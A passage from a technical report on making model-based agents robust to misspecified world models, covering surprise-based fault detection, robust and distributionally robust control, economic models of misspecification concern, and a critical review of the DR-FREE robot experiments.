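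Both methods can test the model only after a real observation. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) applies the test during planning. A second network, trained on the same data as the world model, reconstructs each state the world model predicts, and does so poorly when the state is unfamiliar. The planner uses the reconstruction error to measure how far a plan strays from the training data, which improved planning significantly.

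This could stop a robot from relying on its model in places it has never been. It would not help with the loading bay after twenty safe trips, because the robot's model predicts another ordinary trip down the short route, and the detector would not flag predicted states that resemble the training data.

### Anomalies that the model absorbs or hides

An alarm based on excess surprise works only if the model makes definite predictions. If a model gives wet and dry floors equal probability, its surprise is 0.69 nats every day, which is exactly its expected surprise. The excess is always zero, so the alarm can never go off, even if the floor is wet for a year.

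Learning can bring a model to a similar state. Suppose the shifted camera's readings are 0.04 metres off, and the model still estimates its noise at 0.01 metres. Each reading then has a $z^2/2$ of about 8 nats, when the model expects 0.5. If the controller learns precision as Baioumy and colleagues propose, its noise estimate rises to about 0.04 metres. The same error then contributes only 0.5 nats, so the camera looks like an imprecise sensor that is working normally. Baioumy and colleagues acknowledge that users get no alert. They also propose running a separate fault detector and learning precision only after it finds a fault, which gave nearly the same accuracy in their test. *Beta Residuals* (2022) also calls the lack of an explicit detection step a key limitation of precision learning, and adds a residual that represents trust in a sensor at a given moment. This residual detected faults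 better than the ones engineers commonly use.

Ordinary counting has the same effect. Suppose forklifts delay the robot on ten of its next 40 trips along the short route, where its model expects 5 percent of trips to be late. If the table stays fixed, ten or more delays have a probability of about one in 48,000, a strong warning that something is going on in the bay. But if the robot updates its counts after every trip, starting from 19 trips on time and one late, its estimate rises to 18 percent, and ten delays in 40 trips no longer look strange. Its designer could preserve the warning by keeping a copy of the old table and testing new data against it before the robot learns from them.

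A missing category is harder to deal with. Changing the threshold would not help with the gas leak in the boiler room, because the agent records only a dry floor and no unusual observation reaches the alarm. The same is true of the beam-bending agent when a bend exceeds its scale. A designer can reduce the problem by testing raw sensor data before the software sorts them into categories, but only for things the sensors can register, so a camera would detect forklifts but not gas.

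Passing a check is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the check would probably have failed if the hazard had been there. Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call a check that meets this condition a severe test. A severe test of the robot's prediction that nobody gets hurt would consist of many more trips past the loading bay.

### Choosing a response

An alarm shows that an observation was improbable under the model, but not why. The methods above respond in very different ways, and each response suits only some causes. Pezzato and colleagues' arm stops using the sensor. That is right if the sensor has failed and another one measures the same thing, but wrong if the sensor is working and the arm has hit something. They state in their first paper that the method covers only sensor faults.

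*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model's surprise to reduce the effect of noisy input on a simulated self-driving car. The agents maintained their performance under several types and levels of noise, with two quite different world models. But if the surprise comes from a real object, such as a forklift, rather than a camera glitch, the car should pay more attention to it.

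*Self-adapting Robotic Agents* describes a system that retrains the robot as it works. Retraining is sensible after a lasting change, such as a worn joint, but pointless after a passing one. The agent could also add a state to its model, though it would still need suitable candidate states.

*Resilient by Design* (2025) leaves the choice of response to active inference. Its PAIR-Agent, which maintains computer networks, infers which faults are present and picks the repair with the lowest expected free energy, calculated from the system states and faults it expects after each repair. This works for faults that its designers included in the model. For any other fault, the agent would choose a repair using the model that has just failed, and a repair that made the fault worse could have the best score. The agent does escalate to human operators for physical interventions, and Mahajan and colleagues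 likewise suggest that a robot should halt and seek help with faults it cannot resolve. The agent could also treat a poor fit as a reason for more caution in every plan, which requires a score that accounts for the model's own possible errors.

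## The case for planning against the worst model nearby

Control engineers have long had to allow for errors in their models, because a controller that is optimal for its model can still fail on a machine that differs from that model by a fraction of one percent.

The classic case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, which combines a linear model of the machine with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Like an active inference agent, it estimates hidden states from noisy readings and acts on the estimates. Engineers already had a guarantee that, when a controller can read every state exactly, the machine stays stable even if it responds to commands half or twice as strongly as the model predicts. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no such guarantee, even for smaller errors, when the controller has to estimate the states.

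Doyle's proof is a single example, a machine with two hidden states and one sensor. Let $m$ be the machine's true response to a command divided by the response in the model. The system becomes unstable if

$$m > 1 + \frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the weight given to errors relative to effort, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbances the model expects. If both are 1, this limit is reached when the machine responds 5.6 percent too strongly. If both are 1,000, it is reached at 0.09 percent. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a discrete-time version in which the controller fails if the response is 0.07 percent too strong or 2 percent too weak.

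Raising $\sigma$ makes the controller expect more noise, but it also shrinks the margin. Doyle remarks that engineers had often thought raising $\sigma$ would make a design less sensitive.

### Bounding an error without describing it

Robust control replaces the single model with a family of models. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe one such family by how each machine responds to a signal of frequency $\omega$:

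$$P(\omega) = P_0(\omega)\,\bigl(1 + W(\omega)\,\Delta(\omega)\bigr), \qquad |\Delta(\omega)| \le 1$$

$P_0$ is the nominal model, the designer's best guess. $W$ is the largest relative error the designer expects at each frequency. $\Delta$ can be any stable response of size 1 or less, and nobody needs to know what it is. If a controller stabilises the nominal model, it stabilises the whole family exactly when

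$$|W(\omega)\,T(\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency}$$

where $T$ is the closed-loop response, meaning how strongly the nominal machine and its controller together pass on a signal.

Suppose $T$ peaks at 2 at some frequency. The system then tolerates model errors below 50 percent at that frequency. With a 40 percent error, a disturbance comes back around the loop at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of its original size, then at 0.64, then at 0.51, and dies away. With a 50 percent error, it can come back at full size on every pass. George Zames proved the general version of this argument, the small-gain theorem, in 1966.

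The condition depends on the size of an error, not its cause. For example, if the model leaves out a delay of 0.1 seconds, the relative error is $|e^{-0.1j\omega} - 1|$, which is 49 percent at 5 radians per second. A closed-loop peak of 2 at that frequency is just low enough to meet the condition.

The family also includes machines with any number of internal states that the model lacks, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. Planning against the whole family therefore protects against unknown unknowns, provided that their effect stays within the bound. Dahleh and colleagues illustrate this with a motor that turns a flexible beam. Their nominal model treats the beam as rigid. Their first controller looks excellent on that model but is unstable on one that includes a single bending mode. Near 5.3 radians per second, the bending makes the rigid model wrong by about 1,500 percent, so the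 closed loop must pass on less than a fifteenth of any signal at that frequency.

Their second controller still uses the rigid model, but it meets the condition at every frequency. It would also cope with further bending modes that fit within the bound. By the formulas in the notes, however, it responds exactly a thousand times more slowly than the first.

The bound cannot cover an unstable mode that the nominal model omits. All the machines in the family get their unstable modes from that model, so the designer must already know about any part of the machine that would run away if left alone.

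### The worst distribution in a set

The delivery robot's model is a table of probabilities, so the bound has to apply to probabilities too. Distributionally robust control chooses the plan $\pi$ that has the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_\pi$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{P \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[c(o)]$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. One of their reasons for using it is the "optimizer's curse", in which a planner that compares many plans with an imperfect model tends to pick one that looks better in the model than it really is. The robot's short route, for example, looks good partly because the model leaves out the forklifts.

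Kuhn and colleagues also point out that planning for the best distribution in the set, instead of the worst, produces the exploration bonuses common in reinforcement learning. Like novelty in active inference, these bonuses lead an agent to favor options it is uncertain about.

To apply this to the two routes, we can use each outcome's penalty under the robot's preferences, $-\ln P^*(o)$, which is 0.11 for reaching the goal, 2.31 for a delay and 6.91 for harm. (This leaves out the part of the risk term that rewards a spread of outcomes.) Under the robot's model, the expected penalty is 0.22 for the short route and 0.55 for the long one. Under the true probabilities, the short route's expected penalty is 0.56.

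One way to define the set is by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The modelled outcome probabilities for the short route are (0.95, 0.05, 0) and the true ones are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), so the total variation between them is 0.05. A set with a radius of 0.05 around the model therefore contains the true distribution, even though the model gives harm zero probability and has no state for forklifts. The set would also cover a loose shelf or an icy ramp, as long as the combined effect moved no more than 5 percent of the probability.

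The worst distribution in this set moves probability from the lowest-cost outcome to the highest-cost one. With a radius of $r$, this raises the expected cost by $r$ times the difference between the two costs, which is 6.80 here.

| | Nominal cost | Worst cost, radius 0.05 for both | Worst cost, radius based on past trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.22 | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| Long route | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

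With equal radii, the robot still takes the short route even though the set contains the true model, because the costs of both routes rise by 0.34. It would switch to the long route only if it trusted its model of that route more than its model of the short one.

The robot's past trips give it a reason to use a larger radius for the short route. It has made 20 trips on that route and 100 on the long one, all without an injury. If the true injury rate were 13.9 percent, the chance of 20 trips without an injury would be one in twenty. For 100 trips, the corresponding rate is 3.0 percent. If the robot uses these rates as the radii, it takes the long route, even though it has no information about forklifts.

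A stronger dislike of harm now also makes a difference, which it did not when the robot fully trusted its model. With the radii from past trips, lowering the preferred probability of harm from one in a thousand to one in a million increases the long route's lead from 0.41 to 1.17.

### KL sets and the exponential cost

Engineers and economists more often define the set by KL divergence. It contains every distribution $P$ with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) \le \rho$, where $P_0$ is the nominal model and $\rho$ is the radius. The radius needed to include the true 5 percent rate of harm depends heavily on the probability of harm under the nominal model. If that probability is one in a thousand, a radius of about 0.148 nats is enough. If it is one in a million, the radius has to be about 0.49 nats. If it is zero, no finite radius is enough, because any distribution that allows harm has infinite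 divergence from the nominal model.

KL sets are popular because nobody has to search them. Suppose that moving away from the nominal model carries a price of $\tau$ per nat. The worst distribution then multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential of the cost and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(o) \;\propto\; P_0(o)\, e^{c(o)/\tau}$$

Substituting this into the problem and choosing the right price gives the dual formula:

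$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| P_0) \,\le\, \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[c] \;=\; \min_{\tau > 0}\left\{ \tau\rho + \tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[e^{c/\tau}\right] \right\}$$

The right-hand side uses only the nominal model. Suppose that model gives the short route a one in a thousand chance of harm, taken from the probability of reaching the goal, and the radius is 0.148. The best price is then about 1.87, and harm counts about 38 times as heavily, relative to its nominal probability, as reaching the goal. The worst distribution has a 14 percent chance of delay and a 3.3 percent chance of harm, and its cost is 0.64. This is above the true cost of 0.56, as it must be, because the set contains the true distribution. Since the formula multiplies nominal probabilities, an outcome with a nominal probability of zero still has a probability of zero in the worst distribution.

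The term with the exponential is the objective of risk-sensitive control, an established method that gives extra weight to rare, bad outcomes. *RAT iLQR* (2020) uses the equivalence to build a controller that solves the risk-sensitive problem under the nominal model and tunes the sensitivity, $1/\tau$, automatically. *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives the same equivalence and notes that the condition for a solution can fail if the sensitivity is too high, which limits how much caution the method can provide.

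A single radius for a whole run also allows the worst distribution to put all its error in a single time step. *Distributionally Robust LQG control under Distributed Uncertainty* (2023) instead sets a separate KL limit for each time step. The solution is again a risk-sensitive controller, but its sensitivity changes over time.

Active inference already uses the identity behind the dual formula. If we replace $c/\tau$ with the log-likelihood and the nominal model with the agent's prior belief, the identity implies that variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

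### When the nominal model rules harm out

A KL set around the robot's original model, which gives harm zero probability on both routes, can make matters worse. The worst distribution in the set must also give harm zero probability, so it makes delays more likely instead. With a radius of 0.148 nats, the chance of a delay rises from 5 to about 21 percent on the short route and from 20 to 44 percent on the long one. The costs become 0.56 for the short route and 1.08 for the long one, and the short route's advantage grows from 0.33 to 0.52.

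*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) explains the pattern. For KL and other smooth divergences, as a planner starts to allow for model error, a plan's worst-case cost initially rises in proportion to the standard deviation of its cost under the nominal model. That standard deviation is 0.88 for the long route and 0.48 for the short one, so the long route's worst-case cost rises faster. A robot that plans robustly against the wrong kind of error can therefore prefer the dangerous short route even more strongly.

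Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, describe this limit on support as a well-known shortcoming of KL sets. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives a divergence called Burg entropy, which removes the limit. A radius of 0.051 nats would then be enough to include the true model of the short route. But the set would also allow the same amount of probability to move to any outcome, however extreme. Total variation has this problem too. If the robot's list of outcomes included the warehouse burning down, the worst distribution would put its 5 percent on that outcome for every route, and forklifts would hardly affect the comparison.

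Gao and Kleywegt's second complaint is that KL divergence ignores how similar two outcomes are. In their example, a camera loses some contrast, so black pixels come out slightly grey and white ones slightly dark. The true image's histogram of grey levels has a KL divergence of 5.05 from the photograph's, while the histogram of an image too dark to show much detail has a divergence of only 2.33. Any KL set large enough to include the true image would also include the dark one.

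### Near misses and Wasserstein sets

Gao and Kleywegt recommend the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Work here means the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves:

$$W_1(P, P_0) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{o,\,z} \gamma(o,z)\, d(o,z)$$

Here $\gamma(o,z)$ is the probability moved from outcome $z$ to outcome $o$, $d(o,z)$ is the distance between them, and the moves must turn $P_0$ into $P$. For the camera, the true image is at a distance of 30.7 and the dark image at 84.0, so a set can include the true image and exclude the dark one.

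Calculating the Wasserstein distance doesn't involve dividing by a nominal probability, so a Wasserstein set can include outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model. Suppose the robot records how closely it passes people, and the gap was half a metre on each of its 20 trips on the short route. A nominal model based on that record gives zero probability to a collision, where the gap is zero. Moving 5 percent of the probability from half a metre to zero takes 0.025 metres of work, so a Wasserstein set with that radius contains a model in which one trip in twenty ends in a collision.

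The worst case has its own dual formula:

$$\max_{W_1(P,P_0)\,\le\,\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[c] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{ \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_0}\Bigl[\max_{o}\,\bigl(c(o) - \lambda\, d(o,z)\bigr)\Bigr] \right\}$$

Each recorded outcome can shift to a worse one, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, whereas in the KL formula recorded outcomes can only gain or lose weight. Gao and Kleywegt show that when the nominal model is a list of $N$ observations and a worst distribution exists, some worst distribution has at most $N+1$ points. This distribution moves each observation somewhere worse and splits at most one of them between two points. For the robot, it turns exactly one of the 20 trips into a collision.

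This set can distinguish between the routes even when both have the same radius. If the robot always passes people at two metres on the long route, the same 0.025 metres of work allows collisions on only 1.25 percent of trips. Suppose only the gaps are uncertain, a collision counts as harm, and the preferred probability of harm is one in a million. The worst-case cost is then 0.90 for the short route and 0.72 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route. With a preferred probability of one in a thousand, it would still take the short route, whose worst-case cost would be 0.56, compared with 0.63 for the long one.

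The advantage depends on near misses appearing in the data. If no forklift happened to move during those 20 trips, the robot may have had two metres of space on both routes. Someone also has to choose a measure of distance between outcomes that reflects danger. Metres work for collisions, but there is no obvious distance between a dry floor and a gas leak.

### Treating every model as an approximation

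Economists have adapted these ideas to people and institutions that have to act on models they do not trust, such as central banks. In the version that Hansen and Sargent developed from robust control, the agent has one model $q$ and ranks each plan $f$ by

$$V(f) = \min_{p}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \right\}$$

Economists maximise utility, $u$, so the worst distribution here minimises it. The agent scores a plan by its expected utility under the worst distribution, $p$, plus $\lambda$ for every nat of divergence between $p$ and the model. A small $\lambda$ means little trust in the model. The formula is the utility version of the exponential cost, with a fixed $\lambda$ in place of $\tau$.

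Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set $Q$ of candidates, such as rival climate models. They call these "structured models" because each has a scientific motivation. Most of decision theory assumes that one of the candidates is true. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues assume that the agent regards them all as simplifications. The charge then depends on the distance to the nearest candidate:

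$$V(f) = \min_{p}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \right\}$$

If $\lambda$ is infinite, the agent considers only the candidates and plans for the worst of them. At lower values it also considers unstructured distributions around them, which the paper calls a "protective belt".

In the earlier example, the robot's two candidate models put the rate of injury at 1 percent and 0.1 percent, but the true rate is 5 percent. If an injury lowers utility by 6.9 units and nothing else affects it, a robot with an infinite $\lambda$ plans for a rate of 1 percent. With $\lambda$ at 4, the worst distribution has a rate of 5.4 percent, which is higher than either candidate's rate and slightly higher than the true one.

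The belt has the same limit on support as a KL set, here because of an axiom. If two plans are certain to give the same result under every structured model, the agent's underlying preference must rank them equally. The axiom is meant to give models with a scientific basis more authority than statistical inventions. But suppose all of the robot's candidates rule out a person stepping into its path. A plan that would hit the person then ranks equally with one that would stop in time. Adding a single candidate that allows the event is enough to change this.

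### Caution that depends on the model's record

A fixed $\lambda$ leaves an agent as worried after years of good predictions as on its first day. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes the worry depend on how well the candidates have explained the past. The agent values an action $a$ by

$$V_t(a) = \sum_{q \in Q} \mu_t(q)\, \min_{p}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_{p}[u(a)] + \frac{1}{\Lambda_t}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_a) \right\}, \qquad \Lambda_t = \frac{\mathrm{LLR}_t}{c\,t}$$

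The agent assesses the worst case around each candidate's prediction for that action, $q_a$, and averages the results using its current beliefs $\mu_t$. LLR is a log-likelihood ratio that measures how much better the best distribution in a much wider class explains the $t$ observations so far than the best candidate does. Dividing by $t$ gives the average shortfall per observation, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly the agent reacts to it. A larger $\Lambda_t$ means more caution, whereas a larger $\lambda$ in the earlier formulas meant less.

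Lanzani illustrates this need with bets on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the agent can decline to bet. The agent has two candidate models, which put the chance of heads at 90 and 40 percent. An ordinary Bayesian settles on 40 percent, which is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so it keeps betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the shortfall settles at 0.081 nats per toss. By the formulas above, the agent then stops betting if $c$ is below 0.2. It avoids the loss but never learns that betting on heads would win on average.

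Lanzani proves that, for a suitable $c$, the agent has two long-run properties. It earns at least nearly as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the outcomes, and if its candidate models are nearly right, it does nearly as well as the best action. In some decision problems, no rule that reacts much more or much less strongly to the average shortfall has both properties. A misspecified agent that is too lenient can end up behaving like the ordinary Bayesian, and one that is too demanding can end up planning for the worst distribution its models do not rule out.

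The proof requires one candidate model to fit best whatever the agent does, so it does not cover the robot's choice of route, where trips on one route give no information about the other. It also requires every candidate to give positive probability to everything that can happen, so a model that gives zero probability to a possible harm violates its assumptions. The right value of $c$ varies from problem to problem.

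A further weakness is that Lanzani's rule would add no caution here, even though the robot's model omits the forklifts. Of the robot's 20 trips on the short route, 19 were on time and one was late, exactly the proportions in its table, so the shortfall is zero. The rule would help more if the forklifts caused delays first. If a quarter of trips ran late when the table predicts 5 percent, the shortfall would be 0.23 nats per trip.

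Caution can also wear off. Lanzani uses the rule to explain cycles in monetary policy. While a central bank's models explain the effects of a conservative policy well, the bank's concern falls, and it eventually tries a more aggressive policy. When the models fail to explain the results, it returns to a conservative one. A robot with the same rule might return to the loading bay after an uneventful period on the long route.

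### Whether the set is just another model

Sceptics can object that an uncertainty set is itself a model. Someone has to choose its centre, shape and size, and the guarantee fails if the true distribution lies outside it. The radius of 0.139 would be too small if the short route injured someone on one trip in five. Making the set enormous doesn't solve the problem. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) describes the radius as the degree of robustness, ranging from complete trust in the nominal model to a set that contains every distribution. At that extreme, both of the robot's routes have a worst cost of 6.91, the cost of certain harm, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

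The objection is correct, but a bound on error requires much less knowledge than a full model does. To model the loading bay properly, a designer would need to know that forklifts work there, when they move and how well their drivers can see. Setting the radii from past trips required only a count of trips, a list of outcomes and the assumption that trips are independent and conditions stay the same. The designer of the beam's controller needed to know how large the error from bending could be at each frequency, but not how many bending modes the beam has. These assumptions can still fail, for instance if a warehouse doubles its forklift traffic and makes the old count misleading. But there are few of them, and an engineer can check each one without first thinking of every hazard.

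Planning without a list of outcomes is harder. Even a set containing every distribution over dry and wet floors would not prepare the boiler-room agent for a gas leak.

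## Robust free energy: the method and its experiments

In 2025, Shafiei and colleagues introduced DR-FREE ("distributionally robust free energy"), a version of robust planning for active inference. An ordinary active inference agent favours actions with low free energy under its model. To allow for the model being wrong, a DR-FREE agent works out the highest free energy each action could produce in any environment close to the model, and favours actions for which this worst case is low.

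### Three models

DR-FREE uses three probability models, each of which gives the chance of the next state after an action.

| Model | Role | In the main rover tests |
|---|---|---|
| True environment, $p$ | What actually happens. The agent does not have this model. | The rover moves as commanded, with about 3 cm of noise per step |
| Trained model, $\bar p$ | What the agent has learned, and the centre of the uncertainty set | A model fitted to distorted position data |
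| Target model, $q$ | What the agent should bring about | A bell curve around the destination, with a spread of 1 cm |

Shafiei and colleagues call $q$ the "generative model", but it doesn't have to describe the world. In the main rover tests it only marks the destination, so it is a kind of preference distribution. This report uses "target model" instead because "generative model" already means the agent's model of its environment. A separate cost function, $c$, covers anything the agent should avoid, such as obstacles.

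### From the worst environment to a policy

The uncertainty set for an action contains every environment whose KL divergence from the trained model is at most $\eta$. This radius can differ between states and between actions. The worst-case cost of an action is

$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar p)\,\le\,\eta} \left\{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + \mathbb{E}_p[c] \right\}$$

The dual formula for KL sets does not apply directly, because it needs a cost that is a plain average over $p$, and the first term here is a divergence. Shafiei and colleagues get round this by splitting the divergence in two:

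$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar p) + \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\ln\frac{\bar p}{q}\right]$$

The first part can be at most $\eta$, and in a continuous problem like the rover's the worst environment uses the whole allowance. The second part is a plain average, so it can join the cost $c$. The dual formula then gives a worst-case cost of $\eta + \tilde c$, where

$$\tilde c = \min_{\tau \ge 0}\left\{ \tau\eta + \tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\!\left[\left(\frac{\bar p}{q}\,e^{c}\right)^{1/\tau}\right] \right\}$$

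At $\tau = 0$, the expression in braces equals the largest value of $c + \ln(\bar p/q)$ on the trained model's support. As with the earlier dual formula, the agent only has to search over one number, $\tau$. The function is convex, so standard software can find its minimum reliably.

Shafiei and colleagues call $\eta + \tilde c$ the "cost of ambiguity", using "ambiguity" in the robust-control sense. Their expansion shows that when the radius is small, $\tilde c$ exceeds the ordinary average cost by about $\sqrt{2\eta}$ times the standard deviation of $c + \ln(\bar p/q)$. To plan several steps, the agent works backwards from the last step and adds the best achievable future cost to $c$.

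The agent then draws its action $u$ from a softmax policy:

$$\pi(u) \;\propto\; q(u)\, e^{-c_u(u) \,-\, \eta(u) \,-\, \tilde c(u)}$$

Here $q(u)$ is a default distribution over actions, which was uniform in the rover tests, and $c_u$ is the cost of the action itself, such as fuel.

A larger radius makes an action less likely, so doubt about the model has the opposite effect from novelty. Shafiei and colleagues also prove that doubt never lowers the best free energy an agent can guarantee. As the radius shrinks to zero, the policy becomes that of an ordinary agent that trusts its model completely.

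### The rover tests

The main experiments used the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that researchers can operate remotely, and its simulator. A rover 11 centimetres wide had to cross a 3-by-2-metre arena to a destination without hitting obstacles. The cost function penalized distance from the destination and closeness to the arena's edge, with six bumps marking the obstacles.

To make the trained model wrong, Shafiei and colleagues drove the rover with random commands and added a tenth of its current position to each recorded next position. Positions are measured from the centre of the arena, so a rover standing still one metre from the centre appeared to jump ten centimetres outwards in one 0.033-second time step. At the platform's top speed, it could cover less than seven millimetres in that time. They fitted the model in three stages, adding more of this distorted data each time.

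In simulation, the DR-FREE rover reached its destination without a collision in every run, at all three stages. It also succeeded in arenas with other layouts and in a recorded run on a physical rover. The comparison agent minimised free energy with the same trained model and costs, but had no uncertainty set. It crashed unless the straight line to the destination was clear, and planning 3, 5, 10 or 50 steps ahead did not help. On the hardware, DR-FREE took 0.22 seconds to compute each action, while the comparison agent took 0.04.

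Shafiei and colleagues set the radius with a formula:

$$\eta = \min\{\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \bar p),\; 100\,\}$$

The radius of each ambiguity set is the divergence of the target model from the trained model's prediction, capped at 100 nats. It is large when the rover's predicted position is far from its destination and falls as the rover gets closer, which the paper describes as growing confidence. The sets were large enough to contain the true environment at every step of the main tests.

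But the formula does not estimate how wrong the trained model is. The error the researchers injected is zero at the centre of the arena and grows towards the edges, wherever the destination is. Since actions with a smaller radius are more likely, the radius acts as a second pull towards the goal.

Two sets of control experiments varied the radius of the uncertainty set. With the distorted model, the rover could still complete the task after a 90 percent cut in the radius, even though the true environment was then sometimes outside the set. With a radius of zero, it sometimes failed. With the correct model, the rover succeeded even at a radius of zero. One would expect these results if the uncertainty set compensates for errors in the model.

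### Why the comparison agent hit the obstacles

The Methods section gives a different reason for the crashes. The comparison agent's policy depends on the sum of the divergence from the target model and the expected cost, and the divergence was so much larger that the obstacles had little effect on the policy.

In the published settings, the divergence from the target model far outweighs the obstacle cost. The target model has a spread of one centimetre, so for a rover one metre from its destination the divergence is about 5,000 nats, and moving one centimetre closer lowers it by about 100. Moving one centimetre away from an obstacle lowers the obstacle cost by at most 5, so an agent that compares the two reductions will drive straight at the goal.

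This explanation does not fit the controls well. The pull of the goal is about as steep with the correct model as with the distorted one, so the zero-radius agent should have hit obstacles in both cases, but it avoided them with the correct model. The same log ratio between trained and target models also appears inside $\tilde c$, so the pull remains in DR-FREE's own policy, and Shafiei and colleagues do not separate the contributions of the goal and the obstacles to $\tilde c$. Numerical details might be involved, since a probability of $e^{-5000}$ is too small for a computer's standard number format and the supplement describes workarounds for underflow. DR-FREE clearly worked where the comparison agent failed, but the reason is less certain than the paper suggests.

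The comparison agent is also a poor stand-in for active inference because the rover's position is never hidden, so the agent has no reason to seek information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tested agents that do seek it on a standard problem called Tiger, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before choosing which to open. The agent's success rate stayed above 96.7 percent even when its assumed hearing accuracy was wrong by as much as 0.15 in either direction. An ordinary planning agent did just as well. However, this tests only the mildest kind of model error, where the model's structure is right and only a number is wrong.

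In the rover arena, planning further ahead could work about as well as planning for the worst case within an uncertainty set. Maximum diffusion (MaxDiff), a reinforcement learning method that pursues rewards while spreading as widely as possible through the available states, uses no uncertainty set. Given the same distorted model as DR-FREE and a planning horizon of two steps, it reached the goal in roughly 25 to 40 percent of runs. With a horizon of 20 steps and 50 sampled trajectories, it succeeded every time, although it sometimes moved erratically near the goal. DR-FREE planned only one step ahead and still succeeded consistently when it took its target model from the two-step version of MaxDiff.

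### A larger radius and a collision

When Shafiei and colleagues increased the radius by 50 percent, the new policy steered the rover into an obstacle, so a larger radius does not necessarily make the rover more careful.

This happens because the policy's exponent contains both the radius $\eta$ and the worst-case term $\tilde c$, and only $\tilde c$ depends on obstacles. As the radius grows, $\tilde c$ stops rising, because it cannot exceed the largest value of $c + \ln(\bar p/q)$ that the trained model allows. The radius has no such limit, so once it is large enough, differences in radius between actions outweigh any difference in the risk of a crash.

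Suppose the rover can drive through an obstacle towards its goal or go round it, and that $\tilde c$ has already stopped rising.

| | Radius | $\tilde c$ | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the obstacle | 10 | 30 | 40 | 2% |
| Round it | 24 | 12 | 36 | 98% |
| Through, radius up by half | 15 | 30 | 45 | 95% |
| Round, radius up by half | 36 | 12 | 48 | 5% |

The obstacle is penalised as much as before, but the detour passes through places where the agent trusts its model less, and the penalty for this has grown by 12 nats, against 5 for the direct path. If both radii had grown by the same amount, the increases would have cancelled out and the rover would still go round the obstacle. The problem is therefore that the radius is uneven as well as large. Shafiei and colleagues likewise write that "risk-averse is not equal to obstacle-avoidance" when doubt is unevenly spread.

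The change in the experiment was probably much bigger than 50 percent. According to the supplement, the researchers applied the larger radius without clipping, which had limited the original radius to 100 nats. If the trained model had learned the true amount of noise, the original radius would reach that cap about 45 centimetres from the destination. Beyond that distance, every action would have the same radius, so the radius would not affect the choice of action. Without the cap, the enlarged radius would be about 750 nats at one metre and would fall by about 15 nats for each centimetre of progress, three times the most that an obstacle could add. The cap may therefore have helped considerably to keep the rover safe.

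The rover's cost function included the obstacle, unlike the robot's model in the forklift example, which contained no sign of the danger. The rover still drove into the obstacle because the penalty for uncertainty outweighed the penalty for a crash. An agent built this way needs a radius that reflects where its model is unreliable, and someone has to check that the resulting penalty stays in proportion to physical harm.

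### The Ant tests

Shafiei and colleagues also tested DR-FREE on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk forwards without falling. Its state consists of 29 numbers and each action of 8. A neural network learned the robot's dynamics from 10,000 data points collected with random actions, so the model's errors came from imperfect learning rather than deliberate distortion. The radius again measured distance from a goal, here a forward speed of one metre per second.

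Each method had 30 runs of up to 1,000 steps. A run ended early if the robot's body got too high or too low, a state labeled "unhealthy" in the simulator.

| Method | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|
| DR-FREE | 0% |
| The same agent with a radius of zero | 6% |
| MaxDiff | 20% |
| NN-MPPI, which samples many action sequences and favours the cheapest | 23% |

DR-FREE also had the highest average reward, above even the top of the other methods' error bars.

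The zero-radius agent is the cleanest comparison because it differs from DR-FREE only in the uncertainty set, but its 6 percent failure rate over 30 runs amounts to about two failures. If the two agents were equally reliable, both failures would occur in the zero-radius agent's runs about one time in four. The gaps to MaxDiff and NN-MPPI are too wide to be due to chance, but both of those methods planned only two steps ahead, the horizon at which MaxDiff had done worst in the rover arena. DR-FREE's thirty runs without a failure are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate, since an agent that fell in 9.5 percent of runs would still have a one in twenty chance of completing all thirty.

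### Hazards outside the tests

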